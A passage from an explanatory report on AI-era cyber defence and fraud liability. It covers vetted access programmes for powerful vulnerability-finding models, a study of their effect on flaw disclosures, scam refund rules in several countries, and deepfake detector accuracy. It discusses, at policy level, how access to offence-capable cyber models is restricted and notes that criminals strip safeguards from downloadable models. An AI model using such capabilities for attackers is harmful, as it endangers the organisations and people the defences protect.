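| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and writing the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

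The lowest tier is fairly easy to enter. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that an independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can apply, and that this tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure. They have to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they also need logins that resist phishing. These precautions are sensible, but they add work for a utility whose technician has other duties. The utility could hire a security firm, but the firm needs separate approval to use the models for clients.

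Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters. Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times as large, because it surveyed only some partners. But finding flaws is only the start. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, which launched two further programmes on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Outside experts made the same point that week, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

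One of the October programmes sends models, engineers and research on attackers to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport. Anthropic is working with security and industrial companies such as Dragos, CrowdStrike and Rockwell Automation, and starting with a small group of providers to learn what works. It had already offered models and technical support to more than half of US states, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026).

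The other programme, OSS Scanner, gives open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. A project that signs up receives a demonstration of each flaw, an explanation and possible patches. Some projects had asked for everything the models found, including findings no person had checked, so the scanner sends reports sooner, but some are wrong and the project's maintainers have to check them. Invalid reports were already a burden on PHP's small security team, so it helps that a project has to ask for the scans.

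Anthropic also offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits cover the use of a model to find a flaw and draft a repair, but not the time maintainers spend deciding whether the repair will break other people's websites. The $4 million in cash could have paid for that time. That sum is about six times what the PHP Foundation received in 2024, but many projects could use it.

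### OpenAI's programmes and the $20,000 share

OpenAI set up its own scheme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, and later in 2026 launched Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models for riskier tasks, such as proving that a flaw can be exploited. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September.

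On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders with few resources. It gives priority to US water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, charities and open-source maintainers, and plans to extend the offer to other countries. After attacks on American water systems, it had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help.

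OpenAI's billion-dollar offer would provide little to each recipient if it were spread widely. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If they shared the whole sum equally, each would get $20,000, and if they shared a tenth of it, each would get $2,000. At $50 an hour, $20,000 would pay a contractor for 400 hours, but most of the offer is the use of OpenAI's models. The utility would still need someone to make the repairs, and some utilities may be unable to use the tools at all.

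OpenAI wants organisations to use up the money within six months, by early March 2027. The deadline gives them a good reason to start quickly, which matters because OpenAI expects AI-enabled attacks to become much more common within months. But new flaws will keep appearing after March, so a utility will need another way to pay for scans.

Government bodies have a longer offer, from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. During that time, every verified federal, state, local or tribal body in the US can use Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Daybreak Red stays at full price. Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount for government customers, listed on its *Partnerships* page. Presumably, a city-owned water utility could use these discounts but a customer-owned cooperative, like the Colorado electric company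 that suffered an intrusion in October, could not. The cooperative could still apply for part of the $1 billion.

### What early access did for thirteen companies

Project Glasswing gave a powerful tool to known companies on a known date, which makes its effects easier to measure than those of most security products. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, collected 177,104 vulnerabilities made public between January 2024 and October 2026. About 12% affected the software of 13 companies with early access (the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May).

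The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic does not allow companies under Chinese control to use its models, so none of these firms could gain access partway through the study. They had other AI tools, including Chinese models. The study therefore measures what Mythos added to those tools, not the effect of AI as a whole.

Let N be the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. Mosk estimated

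log(1 + N) = (firm's usual level) + (month's general level) + β × (access to Mythos),

where the last term counts only for the 13 companies after they gained access. The estimate of β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the companies disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms'. Each disclosed about 36 more a month, up from an average of 29. The number of high-impact flaws, which can do the most damage, rose by about 150%, so the companies weren't just publishing trivial finds.

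Chinese firms are an awkward comparison because most disclose very few flaws and Chinese law restricts how they report them. Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure changed around the launch, and a test that set the launch date a year earlier showed no effect. But disclosures by the 13 rose by only about 40% relative to those by 26 large companies outside China, and that estimate is less certain.

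Timing probably explains much of the gap between these results. The comparison with the 26 companies stops in May because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. In the comparison with the Chinese firms, the 13 companies' disclosures also rose by only about 27% and 68% in the first two months of access, and the increases were larger in most later months. Early access clearly helped the 13 companies find more flaws, but the "more than doubled" figure relies on months for which only the Chinese comparison is available.

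The companies' own teams found about 4 of the disclosed flaws per company each month before they had access to Mythos and 32 afterwards. This is good evidence that Mythos, and not just a general rush to report flaws, caused part of the increase.

Repairs did not slow down. Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% for flaws that outside researchers reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes such reports to software companies. Distributors of the Linux operating system still typically passed on a repair within a day.

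However, these figures include only disclosed flaws, and companies usually wait for a repair before disclosing. Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month among the 13 companies. Some of the remaining flaws may be in private code that never appears in public records, but many are probably waiting for someone to check or repair them. If so, checking and repair are the bottleneck, and the study couldn't observe the flaws held up there.

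### Outside researchers moved to other software

Independent researchers also look for flaws in large companies' software, often for a reward. They were now competing without Mythos against company teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had received credit for finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working.

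Because of Mythos, people who look for flaws in order to get them fixed seem to have turned to companies outside the programme. A burglar alarm may harm the neighbours by sending burglars to them, but this diversion gave those companies some extra help, provided that they could deal with the reports.

The effect was small, though. It comes to about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the 13 companies' software, or roughly 40 fewer a month for the whole group. Some of the decline may also continue a trend from 2025. Meanwhile, total outside reports to the 13 companies roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Public AI models may have made it easier for newcomers to find flaws. The companies therefore did not lose outside help overall, even though some experienced researchers moved elsewhere.

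### Whether attackers turned to other targets

Attackers also learn about a flaw from every disclosure, and many users install patches slowly. Mosk therefore checked how many flaws attackers had exploited. The table gives changes in percentage points for the companies with Mythos, relative to each comparison group.

| Share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms elsewhere |
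|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | Down 0.8 | Down 0.9 |
| Within one month of disclosure | Down 0.9 | Down 0.6, possibly chance |
| Within three months of disclosure | Down 0.8, possibly chance | Down 1.2 |

The fall of 0.9 points within a month is about two thirds of the earlier rate, 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. Before and after the launch, the 13 companies together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before Mythos, that was 1.7% of about 380 disclosures. Adding another 470 disclosures that attackers ignore brings the total to 850 and lowers the share to 0.8% without preventing any attacks.

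The share of flaws under attack also depends on how the flaws are found. Companies often learn of a flaw because someone is already using it in an attack, but a flaw that a model finds by reading code has usually not been used. Adding many such flaws lowers the share almost automatically. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

The extra repairs may still prevent attacks later, when criminals have similar models and could have found the same flaws. Attackers had probably prepared many of their 2026 attacks before Mythos existed, and each month they exploit only about four of the companies' flaws before disclosure, so six months is too short to detect much of a fall.

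Mosk did not test for diversion, and the results contain no clear sign of it. If attackers had switched from the 13 companies' software to that of the 26 other large companies, the number of exploited flaws should have fallen in the first group relative to the second. It did not, although the data are too sparse to rule out a moderate change. A shift towards Chinese products would be even harder to detect. Before the launch, the first public evidence of an attack typically came 175 days after a flaw was disclosed in a Chinese product, but on the same day for the 13 companies' products, so many attacks on Chinese products since April would not yet be on record.

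The data also show whose software attackers exploited, but not whose computers they broke into. If attackers had switched from banks to water utilities but kept using the same flaw in Windows, Mosk's figures would be unchanged. It is therefore still an open question whether good protection diverts attackers from organisations that can afford it to those that can't.

The number of flaws in the 13 companies' products with published, working attack code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 large companies, roughly in line with disclosures. This did not measurably increase attacks within three months. But an organisation that patches slowly, such as a utility six months behind on its updates, now has more flaws for which an attacker can download a ready-made tool.

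### Exclusive tools and shared patches

The water utility did not have Mythos in April, as Microsoft did, but when Microsoft uses it to repair Windows, the utility can still install the same patch as the bank. As with PHP, access to the tool was exclusive but the patch was open to everyone. Mosk had no data on whether users installed the patches, so the study can't show how much users benefited.

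For this reason, Anthropic's choice of large software suppliers makes more sense. Suppose it has time to vet one more organisation, either a supplier whose software runs at 100,000 utilities and clinics or one of those utilities. If the supplier fixes a serious flaw and only 30% of its customers install the patch, 30,000 organisations are safer, whereas scanning the utility's own website would help only that utility. Starting with organisations whose code others rely on can therefore do more for small organisations than giving a few of them the tool directly.

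This reasoning is weaker for the partners' private systems. JPMorganChase can use Mythos on code that only JPMorganChase runs, which protects the bank and its customers but not other banks. A supplier's patches also can't fix a weak password at the water utility, or a pump controller mistakenly connected to the internet. Somebody has to examine the utility's own systems for those problems. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

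### Firms and countries left out

All twelve launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and they include some of the richest companies in the world. Giving them Mythos first, with up to $100 million in credits, looks like help for those who needed it least. It may also have given them an advantage over competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security, for example, and a rival without Mythos would have had worse tools for finding flaws in its own products. The benefit to the partners' customers is a good answer to the complaint about helping rich companies, but it doesn't address the possible disadvantage to their competitors.

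Companies elsewhere had to wait until June unless they were among the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had not named, and Chinese and Russian companies still can't use its models. Some of the harm falls on the customers of these Chinese and Russian companies. Attackers often take over large numbers of Chinese-made routers and cameras to use in further attacks, so an unrepaired router can also harm people who never bought one.

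There is also a serious case for excluding Chinese companies. Since 2021 Chinese law has required them to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. If a Chinese router company had Mythos, the government could learn of many flaws long before customers had patches. A service that scanned the routers and gave the manufacturer only finished patches would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a patch also reveals the flaw. Mosk compares Anthropic's rules to an export control set by a private company.

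On 12 June, three days after Mythos 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Earlier in June, about 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Glasswing, Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations resume, about 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI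 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A hospital abroad that relied on Mythos 5 would have lost it that evening, with no say in the decision. London's fire insurers, by contrast, gave notice in 1862 and kept their brigade running until the public one took over in 1866. Under its terms, Anthropic too can narrow or end a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some power of this kind is necessary because a criminal might pass the vetting or steal a member's account, but defenders who depend on one model need a fallback.

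Defenders can use public models for many tasks. Anthropic's public models can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without special approval. In June Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the simple flaws that had apparently prompted the government's order. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but independent tests also show that public models are useful. Mosk cites a test on 898 real flaws in which Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120, about three quarters as many. The gap was wider on another test, which a US government body used, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

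If cheaper public models are nearly as good as Mythos, outsiders lose less by being excluded, but keeping Mythos from attackers also achieves less. Safeguards hinder criminals who use public models, but criminals can remove them from models that anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese downloadable models performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Repairing PHP2Shell took 71 days, not counting the time administrators then needed to install the patch.

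## Fraud detection and who bears the loss

Criminals can trick people into sending them money even when those people's computers are patched. Suppose a retired man in Leeds gets a call from a criminal who has used AI to copy his daughter's voice from a video she posted online. He hears what sounds like his daughter crying and saying she has crashed a hire car and needs £4,000 straight away, but the bank account belongs to a stranger. Several businesses handle the call or the payment, and any of them might stop the scam. How hard they try depends partly on who loses the £4,000 if they fail.

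### Where the transfer could be stopped

The phone network can check whether a call really comes from the number on the screen. In the United States, the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that records how sure it is of the number, and the company that delivers the call verifies the signature. Networks also block or label numbers that make thousands of short calls or attract complaints. None of these checks examines the voice, so a single call from a newly bought SIM card may get through. All customers pay for the basic checks through their bills, but some companies keep extra features for premium subscribers.

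The father's phone could analyse the conversation. Google's Scam Detection, which reached its newer Pixel phones in 2025, uses an AI model on the phone to look for patterns typical of scams, such as pressure to move money at once, and alerts the user during the call. Other software tries to recognise a synthetic voice from its sound. The buyer pays for Scam Detection in the price of the phone, and people with older phones go without. At launch, users had to switch it on for calls, and it did not monitor calls from their contacts, so it might have missed a criminal who faked the daughter's number.

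If a scam call comes through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, encryption prevents the company from listening. The company can still see that an account is new or has contacted many strangers, and it can warn the recipient or close the account. Users don't pay for this protection, so nobody goes without it for lack of money, but the company decides how much to spend on it.

The father's bank has more information. It compares the name he typed with the name on the receiving account, gives the payment a risk score, and can hold a suspicious payment while someone calls him. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes specialist teams whose job on these calls is "breaking the spell". The bank doesn't charge him separately for these checks, but he gets only the ones it has chosen to buy.

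He would have one more chance if he went to a branch instead of paying through an app, because branch staff who suspect a scam can call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. Staff made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million of losses, or nearly £4,900 per call, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

The last check is at the bank that receives the money. Criminals usually collect payments through "mules", people who let others use their accounts. A bank may notice that a student's account has received £4,000 and that someone is trying to move it on within minutes. Freezing the account protects customers of every other bank too. The father has no influence over this check, because the criminal chose the account. According to Frontier Economics, the banks and payment firms that received the most scam money in 2023, relative to their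 total payments, took in 25 to 40 times as much as those that received the least. Once the money has moved on, it is usually gone. Under Britain's current rules, sending banks have recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims.

### How much people lose, and how much of it involves AI

Americans reported losing almost $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, which summarises FBI figures. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of this, and people in their 30s and 40s reported $4.6 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. AARP says the older group's losses rose about 60% from 2024, while HSToday says 37%. AARP's figure fits better, because the FBI reported about $4.9 billion in losses for that group in 2024.

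The US Federal Trade Commission counted $12.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024, both online and offline. In its data, people in their twenties reported losing money more often than people in their seventies, but the older victims typically lost more.

British banks separate unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the customer's permission, from authorised fraud, in which the customer is tricked into making it. The father's transfer would be authorised fraud. Authorised fraud cost £576.4 million in 2025, up 19%, while unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703.4 million. In the first half of 2026, authorised fraud cost another £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The distinction matters to victims because banks have to refund most unauthorised payments by law, and victims of unauthorised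 fraud get all their money back in over 98% of cases (UK Finance, 2025).

AI's contribution is much harder to measure. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 figures. It received over 22,000, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 4% of all reported losses, and the FBI says the figure could be too low. Victims may not realize that a voice was fake, or may mistake a good human impression for AI. The total also doesn't measure how much AI added to losses, since some of the scams would have worked without it.

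Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. The other $261 million includes losses to scams that use AI to impersonate relatives. Americans aged 60 and over lost $352 million to AI-related scams, according to AARP. This is 39% of the AI total, close to their 37% share of all losses, so the complaints are not evidence that AI scams fall especially heavily on older people.

City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports a warning from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, that criminals use AI to imitate friends and family. UK Finance's loss figures don't record which scams used AI. Such scams would presumably fall under impersonation scams other than those in which the caller poses as a bank or the police. Losses in that category were £36.9 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. AI may be making the calls more convincing while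 banks get better at stopping the payments, but the losses don't yet show this. The big increase was in investment scams, where losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million.

### What individuals can buy

American phone companies offer basic blocking of suspected scam calls for free. In 2025 the premium versions from Verizon and T-Mobile cost about $4 a month for one line and mainly added convenience, such as showing the names of unknown callers or sending whole categories of calls to voicemail. These features might help someone who gets many nuisance calls, but they would do little against one convincing scam call from an ordinary number.

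Scam detection built into a phone costs much more for someone who doesn't otherwise need a new one. Google's cheapest Pixel of 2025, the 9a, went on sale at $499. Like other software, scam detection costs little to provide to one more user, but a large AI model may not run on an old phone.

Identity-protection services monitor credit records and lists of stolen data for signs that someone is using the customer's details. LifeLock's individual plans ranged from about $12 to $35 a month in 2025. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2017 that such services offer some benefits but do little to prevent fraud, since monitoring usually detects it after it has begun. Americans can also freeze their credit records for free, which makes it harder for a criminal to borrow in their name. Neither monitoring nor a freeze would stop the father from sending the £4,000.

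The United States has roughly 80 million people aged 60 or over, so their reported losses in 2025 averaged a little under $100 per person. A $12-a-month plan costs $144 a year. Even if it prevented every reported loss, it would cost the average older person more than it saved. Many victims don't report their losses, and some people are at much higher risk than average, so a plan could still make sense for someone whose details have already been stolen. But a bank can spread the cost of fraud checks over millions of customers, including those who would never have thought to buy protection.

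### A £1 check that prevents £3 of losses

Suppose a new check would cost a bank £1 per customer a year and prevent £3 of expected losses. The check is clearly worth buying for the bank and its customers together. But if the bank bears only a share s of the losses, the check saves it 3s pounds, so it gains from buying only when

3s > 1, or s > 1/3.

British figures from before and after October 2024 fall on both sides of this threshold. In 2023 most large banks belonged to a voluntary code on refunds. Frontier Economics found that members refunded 68% of what their customers lost to authorised fraud, while firms outside the code refunded 17%. Since October 2024, refunds have been compulsory for eligible victims, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims of eligible scams have received 88% of their money back. Frontier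 Economics puts refunds at 65% of all domestic scam losses, including many that the rule does not cover.

| Business deciding whether to buy the check | Share of the loss it bears | What the £1 check saves it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank outside the voluntary code, 2023 | 17% | £0.51 |
| Sending bank in the voluntary code, 2023 | 68% | £2.04 |
| Sending or receiving bank now, eligible scams | 44% | £1.32 |
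| Sending or receiving bank now, all domestic scams | 32.5% | £0.98 |
| Phone network or online platform | 0% | £0.00 |

Splitting the refund gives receiving banks a reason to look for money mules. They had little reason to do so when the sending bank paid. But the split also gives sending banks that used to belong to the code less incentive to stop scams. If either bank could stop a scam alone, each now saves only half of the refund by doing so, and a check that stops a typical mix of domestic scams costs a bank slightly more than it saves in refunds. The bank would probably still buy the check, because preventing a scam also spares it the work of handling a claim and may keep a customer.

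The banks' main complaint is about the bottom row of the table. In 2025, 66% of authorised fraud cases began online and 17% began by phone or text, although the phone and text cases tended to be larger and made up 28% of losses. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the losses, but UK Finance also describes a trial suggesting that platforms could catch more fraud, in which a large platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts after UK Finance shared intelligence with it. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, which would at least put some pressure on the platform owners' reputations.

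### Britain's compulsory refunds

Under the British rule, the father's bank would normally have to refund him up to £85,000 within five business days, though it could deduct up to £100. It could refuse if he had shown too little caution, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, unless a vulnerability had affected his ability to protect himself. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses. It doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, so the father could lose all the money he sent if the criminal gave him a foreign account number.

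Frontier Economics, which the PSR hired to evaluate the rule, compared the rule's first year with 2023. The value of scam payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses, but because losses were lower, banks and other payment firms paid out about the same total as before.

This does not necessarily contradict the 19% rise that UK Finance reported for 2025, because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take a year and a half on average to report them, so many of the claims in the 2025 total probably involve payments made before the rule. This delay also makes the 21% figure a poor measure of investment scams, the most expensive kind.

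The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the highest rates of scam money cut those rates by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this would have happened anyway, since a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved later. But the interviews also support the view that the rule caused the fall. One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary code said its potential refund bill led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then bought new detection models, started holding risky payments and lost about half as much as it had forecast.

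Some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, much as car thieves in Mexico turned to states without LoJack. After several stable years, losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer group Which? (2026) also points to a sharp rise in scam transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either.

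This diversion could cancel most of the rule's measured benefit. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule cost firms £44–56 million a year in fraud prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Scams that victims had not yet reported might add £18 million. Even with that addition, if the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in foreign payments, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. About 43% of the prevented domestic scams, by value, would then have moved abroad, compared with the 18% of prevented thefts that moved between states in Mexico. However, these estimates assume that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. If better AI tools were already increasing fraud, the rule prevented more than £73 million of it.

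Authorised fraud cases rose by 25% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter. Late reporting can't explain most of that, because 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for something that never arrives and usually notices fairly soon. The PSR's count of eligible claims was steadier, at least up to March, so part of the growth may be in payments outside the rule.

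### Careless customers, higher prices and refused payments

The data so far show no sign that compulsory refunds make customers less careful, as critics worry they will. Mayor Crocker of South Fulton reasoned the same way when he thought nobody would subscribe to a fire service that also came to non-subscribers. Banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months and about 2% in early 2026. Claims that banks could show to be false made up 0.5% of the total value.

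Those low rates are weaker evidence than they look. Several banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of caution was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed. People can't become careless because of a refund they haven't heard of, so carelessness could still increase as more of them learn about it. But many victims feel distress and shame long afterwards, so people have a reason to be careful even if they expect a refund.

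Higher prices seem a smaller problem. If banks passed the whole £44–56 million on to customers, it would come to about £1 a year for each British adult. For most firms, the annual cost of refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one it rose by 2.6%. Smaller firms find it harder to absorb such costs, and if some of them closed or stayed out of the market, weaker competition might raise prices.

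A bank that has to pay for scams may hold too many honest payments. Suppose a customer wants to send £2,000, with a 2% chance that the recipient is a criminal. The expected loss is £40, of which the bank bears £17.60 at a 44% share. Holding the payment costs the bank £2 for a phone call, but the delay costs the customer £60 because the seller sells the goods to someone else. The bank gains by holding the payment, even though the delay costs more than the expected loss from fraud. Making banks liable therefore corrects one bad incentive but can create another, unless customers leave banks that hold too many payments.

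Frontier Economics found more delays and warnings, mainly for payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad and for customers who seemed vulnerable or might be money mules. Use of Britain's instant payment system kept growing, and at one provider the share of customers who completed a payment stayed about the same. But the evaluation gives no figure for honest payments that banks refused or for people who could not open an account because they looked risky. Before the rule began, the PSR estimated that delays and extra checks would cost consumers £6–25 million a year. Subtracting that from the main estimate of £17–29 million could leave between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million.

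Protection also still depends on where someone banks. Former members of the voluntary code now refund 48–94% of their customers' losses, and other firms refund 21–45%. Some of this variation comes from differences in record-keeping and types of scam, and some comes from the firms' own decisions. For example, firms treated the customer as vulnerable in 2% to 38% of claims. Customers are unlikely to learn how their firm makes these decisions before they need a refund.

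### Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework

Singapore makes a company pay for a customer's loss only if the company has failed in a specified duty. Since December 2024, banks have had to send instant alerts about outgoing payments, let customers freeze their accounts at any hour, and impose a 12-hour wait on risky actions after a customer sets up a new security token. Phone companies have to block text messages from unauthorised senders and filter messages that contain known malicious links. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

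The framework gives phone companies a share of the liability, which the British rule doesn't, and gives customers a reason to stay careful. But companies have little reason to go beyond the list. If the £1 check isn't on it, the bank saves nothing under the framework by buying it, even if the check would prevent £3 of losses. The government therefore has to update the list as criminals change their methods.

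The framework would not help the father, because it excludes payments that victims make themselves. It covers phishing, in which a criminal poses as a legitimate organisation, obtains a customer's login details through a fake website or message and uses them to take money. Singapore deals with some payments made by victims through a separate law, in force since July 2025, that lets the police temporarily restrict the bank account of someone who insists on paying a suspected scammer. This protects people from a loss that nobody would refund, but it is a much stronger intervention than a bank's warning, because the state is stopping adults from using their own money.

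Singapore's police reported scam losses of S$456.4 million in the first half of 2025, about 13% less than a year earlier. Most of the losses came from types of scam that the framework does not cover, so the fall is very weak evidence about whether the framework works.

### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's law, which Parliament passed in February 2025, spreads responsibility furthest. It is designed to cover banks, phone companies and digital platforms, including social media and messaging services. They must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, or face fines of up to around A$50 million. Victims don't automatically get a refund. The father would have to complain to the companies involved. If they refused to pay, he would have to take the case to an ombudsman, who could make them compensate him if they had not met their duties.

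This could give a messaging company a real cost where the last row of the table shows zero. The amount would depend on how often victims can prove a failure. A platform that expected to pay a quarter of the losses from the scams it carried still wouldn't buy the £1 check, although the risk of a large fine might persuade it to. Victims may struggle to prove a failure because the companies hold the records of what they checked. The British rule is much simpler for victims, who don't need to show that a bank did anything wrong.

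The duties apply to an industry only after the government has designated it, so they will take time to affect losses. Reported losses fell by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, before Parliament passed the law, so a simple comparison of losses before and after it could overstate the law's effect.

### Call blocking without a separate charge

The US TRACED Act of 2019 limits how phone companies charge for protection but doesn't change who is liable for fraud losses. It required the Federal Communications Commission to ensure that phone companies don't add a separate charge to consumers' bills for call blocking or for verifying callers' numbers. Companies can still sell premium features, and they can recover the cost of blocking and verification through their general prices, which spreads it across customers much as a compulsory fire fee does.

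The higher price is hard to object to here, because blocking software costs little per customer. Wrongly blocked calls are a more serious concern, since a hospital that calls many patients in one morning can look like a spammer. The Act therefore also required a free way for callers to get such mistakes corrected.

The ban on separate charges guarantees customers access to whatever blocking the company provides, but gives the company little reason to make it effective. An American phone company doesn't normally have to refund a customer who was deceived by a call it carried. American banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments, but not payments that a customer was tricked into making. The signatures that verify callers' numbers don't work on older parts of the phone network, so some landline customers get less protection from the same law.

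The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 58 billion automated calls in 2019 and 53 billion in 2024. These totals include reminders from pharmacies and schools, so they are a poor measure of fraud, and nobody knows how many calls there would have been without the Act. Still, they suggest that free blocking has not made automated calling unprofitable. A criminal with a cloned voice needs far fewer calls to make money, and most of them would look like ordinary calls on the network.

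## Deepfake screening by paid detectors, platforms and free services

When a scam call comes from an ordinary number, software could still check the caller's voice. Forensic detectors examine a recording, image or video for traces that AI tends to leave. Provenance tools look for a mark that an AI company or camera maker attached to the file. Anyone can now check for several kinds of mark for free, while businesses buy most forensic detection. But criminals can choose AI tools that add no mark, so the free checks work least well against people who plan to deceive.

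### Detectors that look for traces

A forensic detector learns to recognise signs of a fake, such as unnatural transitions between sounds or a faint boundary where one face has replaced another. It gives each file a score, and the user or seller chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The detector can work without help from whoever made the fake.

Deepfake detectors often fail on fakes made by generators unlike those in their training data. Phone lines discard much of the detail in a voice and messaging apps compress video, which can remove the traces detectors look for. Detectors can also wrongly flag a real recording that is noisy or heavily edited.

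Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing gives 50%. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that one detector had an AUC of about 99% on controlled collections but 80–81% on WildDeepfake, a set of fakes from the internet.

Other detectors do much worse outside the laboratory. Researchers at the non-profit TrueMedia.org and several universities collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people came across in 2024. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) reports that the AUC of leading free detectors was 50% lower on this video than on older tests, 48% lower on the audio and 45% lower on the images. A video detector that had scored 96% would fall to about 48%, no better than chance. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic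 analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

Commercial detectors may owe much of their advantage to careful tuning. On one collection of images, the best commercial detector was right 82% of the time, and three free models were right 61–69% of the time. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, got 81% from a simple free model by improving its training settings. They tuned it for this collection, so it might do worse on other images. Still, a small newsroom with a capable programmer may not need the most expensive product.

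For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 fake images with recent tools. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%, and compressing or enhancing an image could make detectors much less accurate.

*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) finds that detectors' scores on standard tests keep rising without a matching improvement on real deepfakes, and cites evidence that many detectors learn shortcuts. For example, if all the fakes in a collection have the same resolution, a detector can score well by recognising the resolution. People are also poor at detecting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers and estimated people's overall accuracy at about 56%.

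### One fake in a thousand calls

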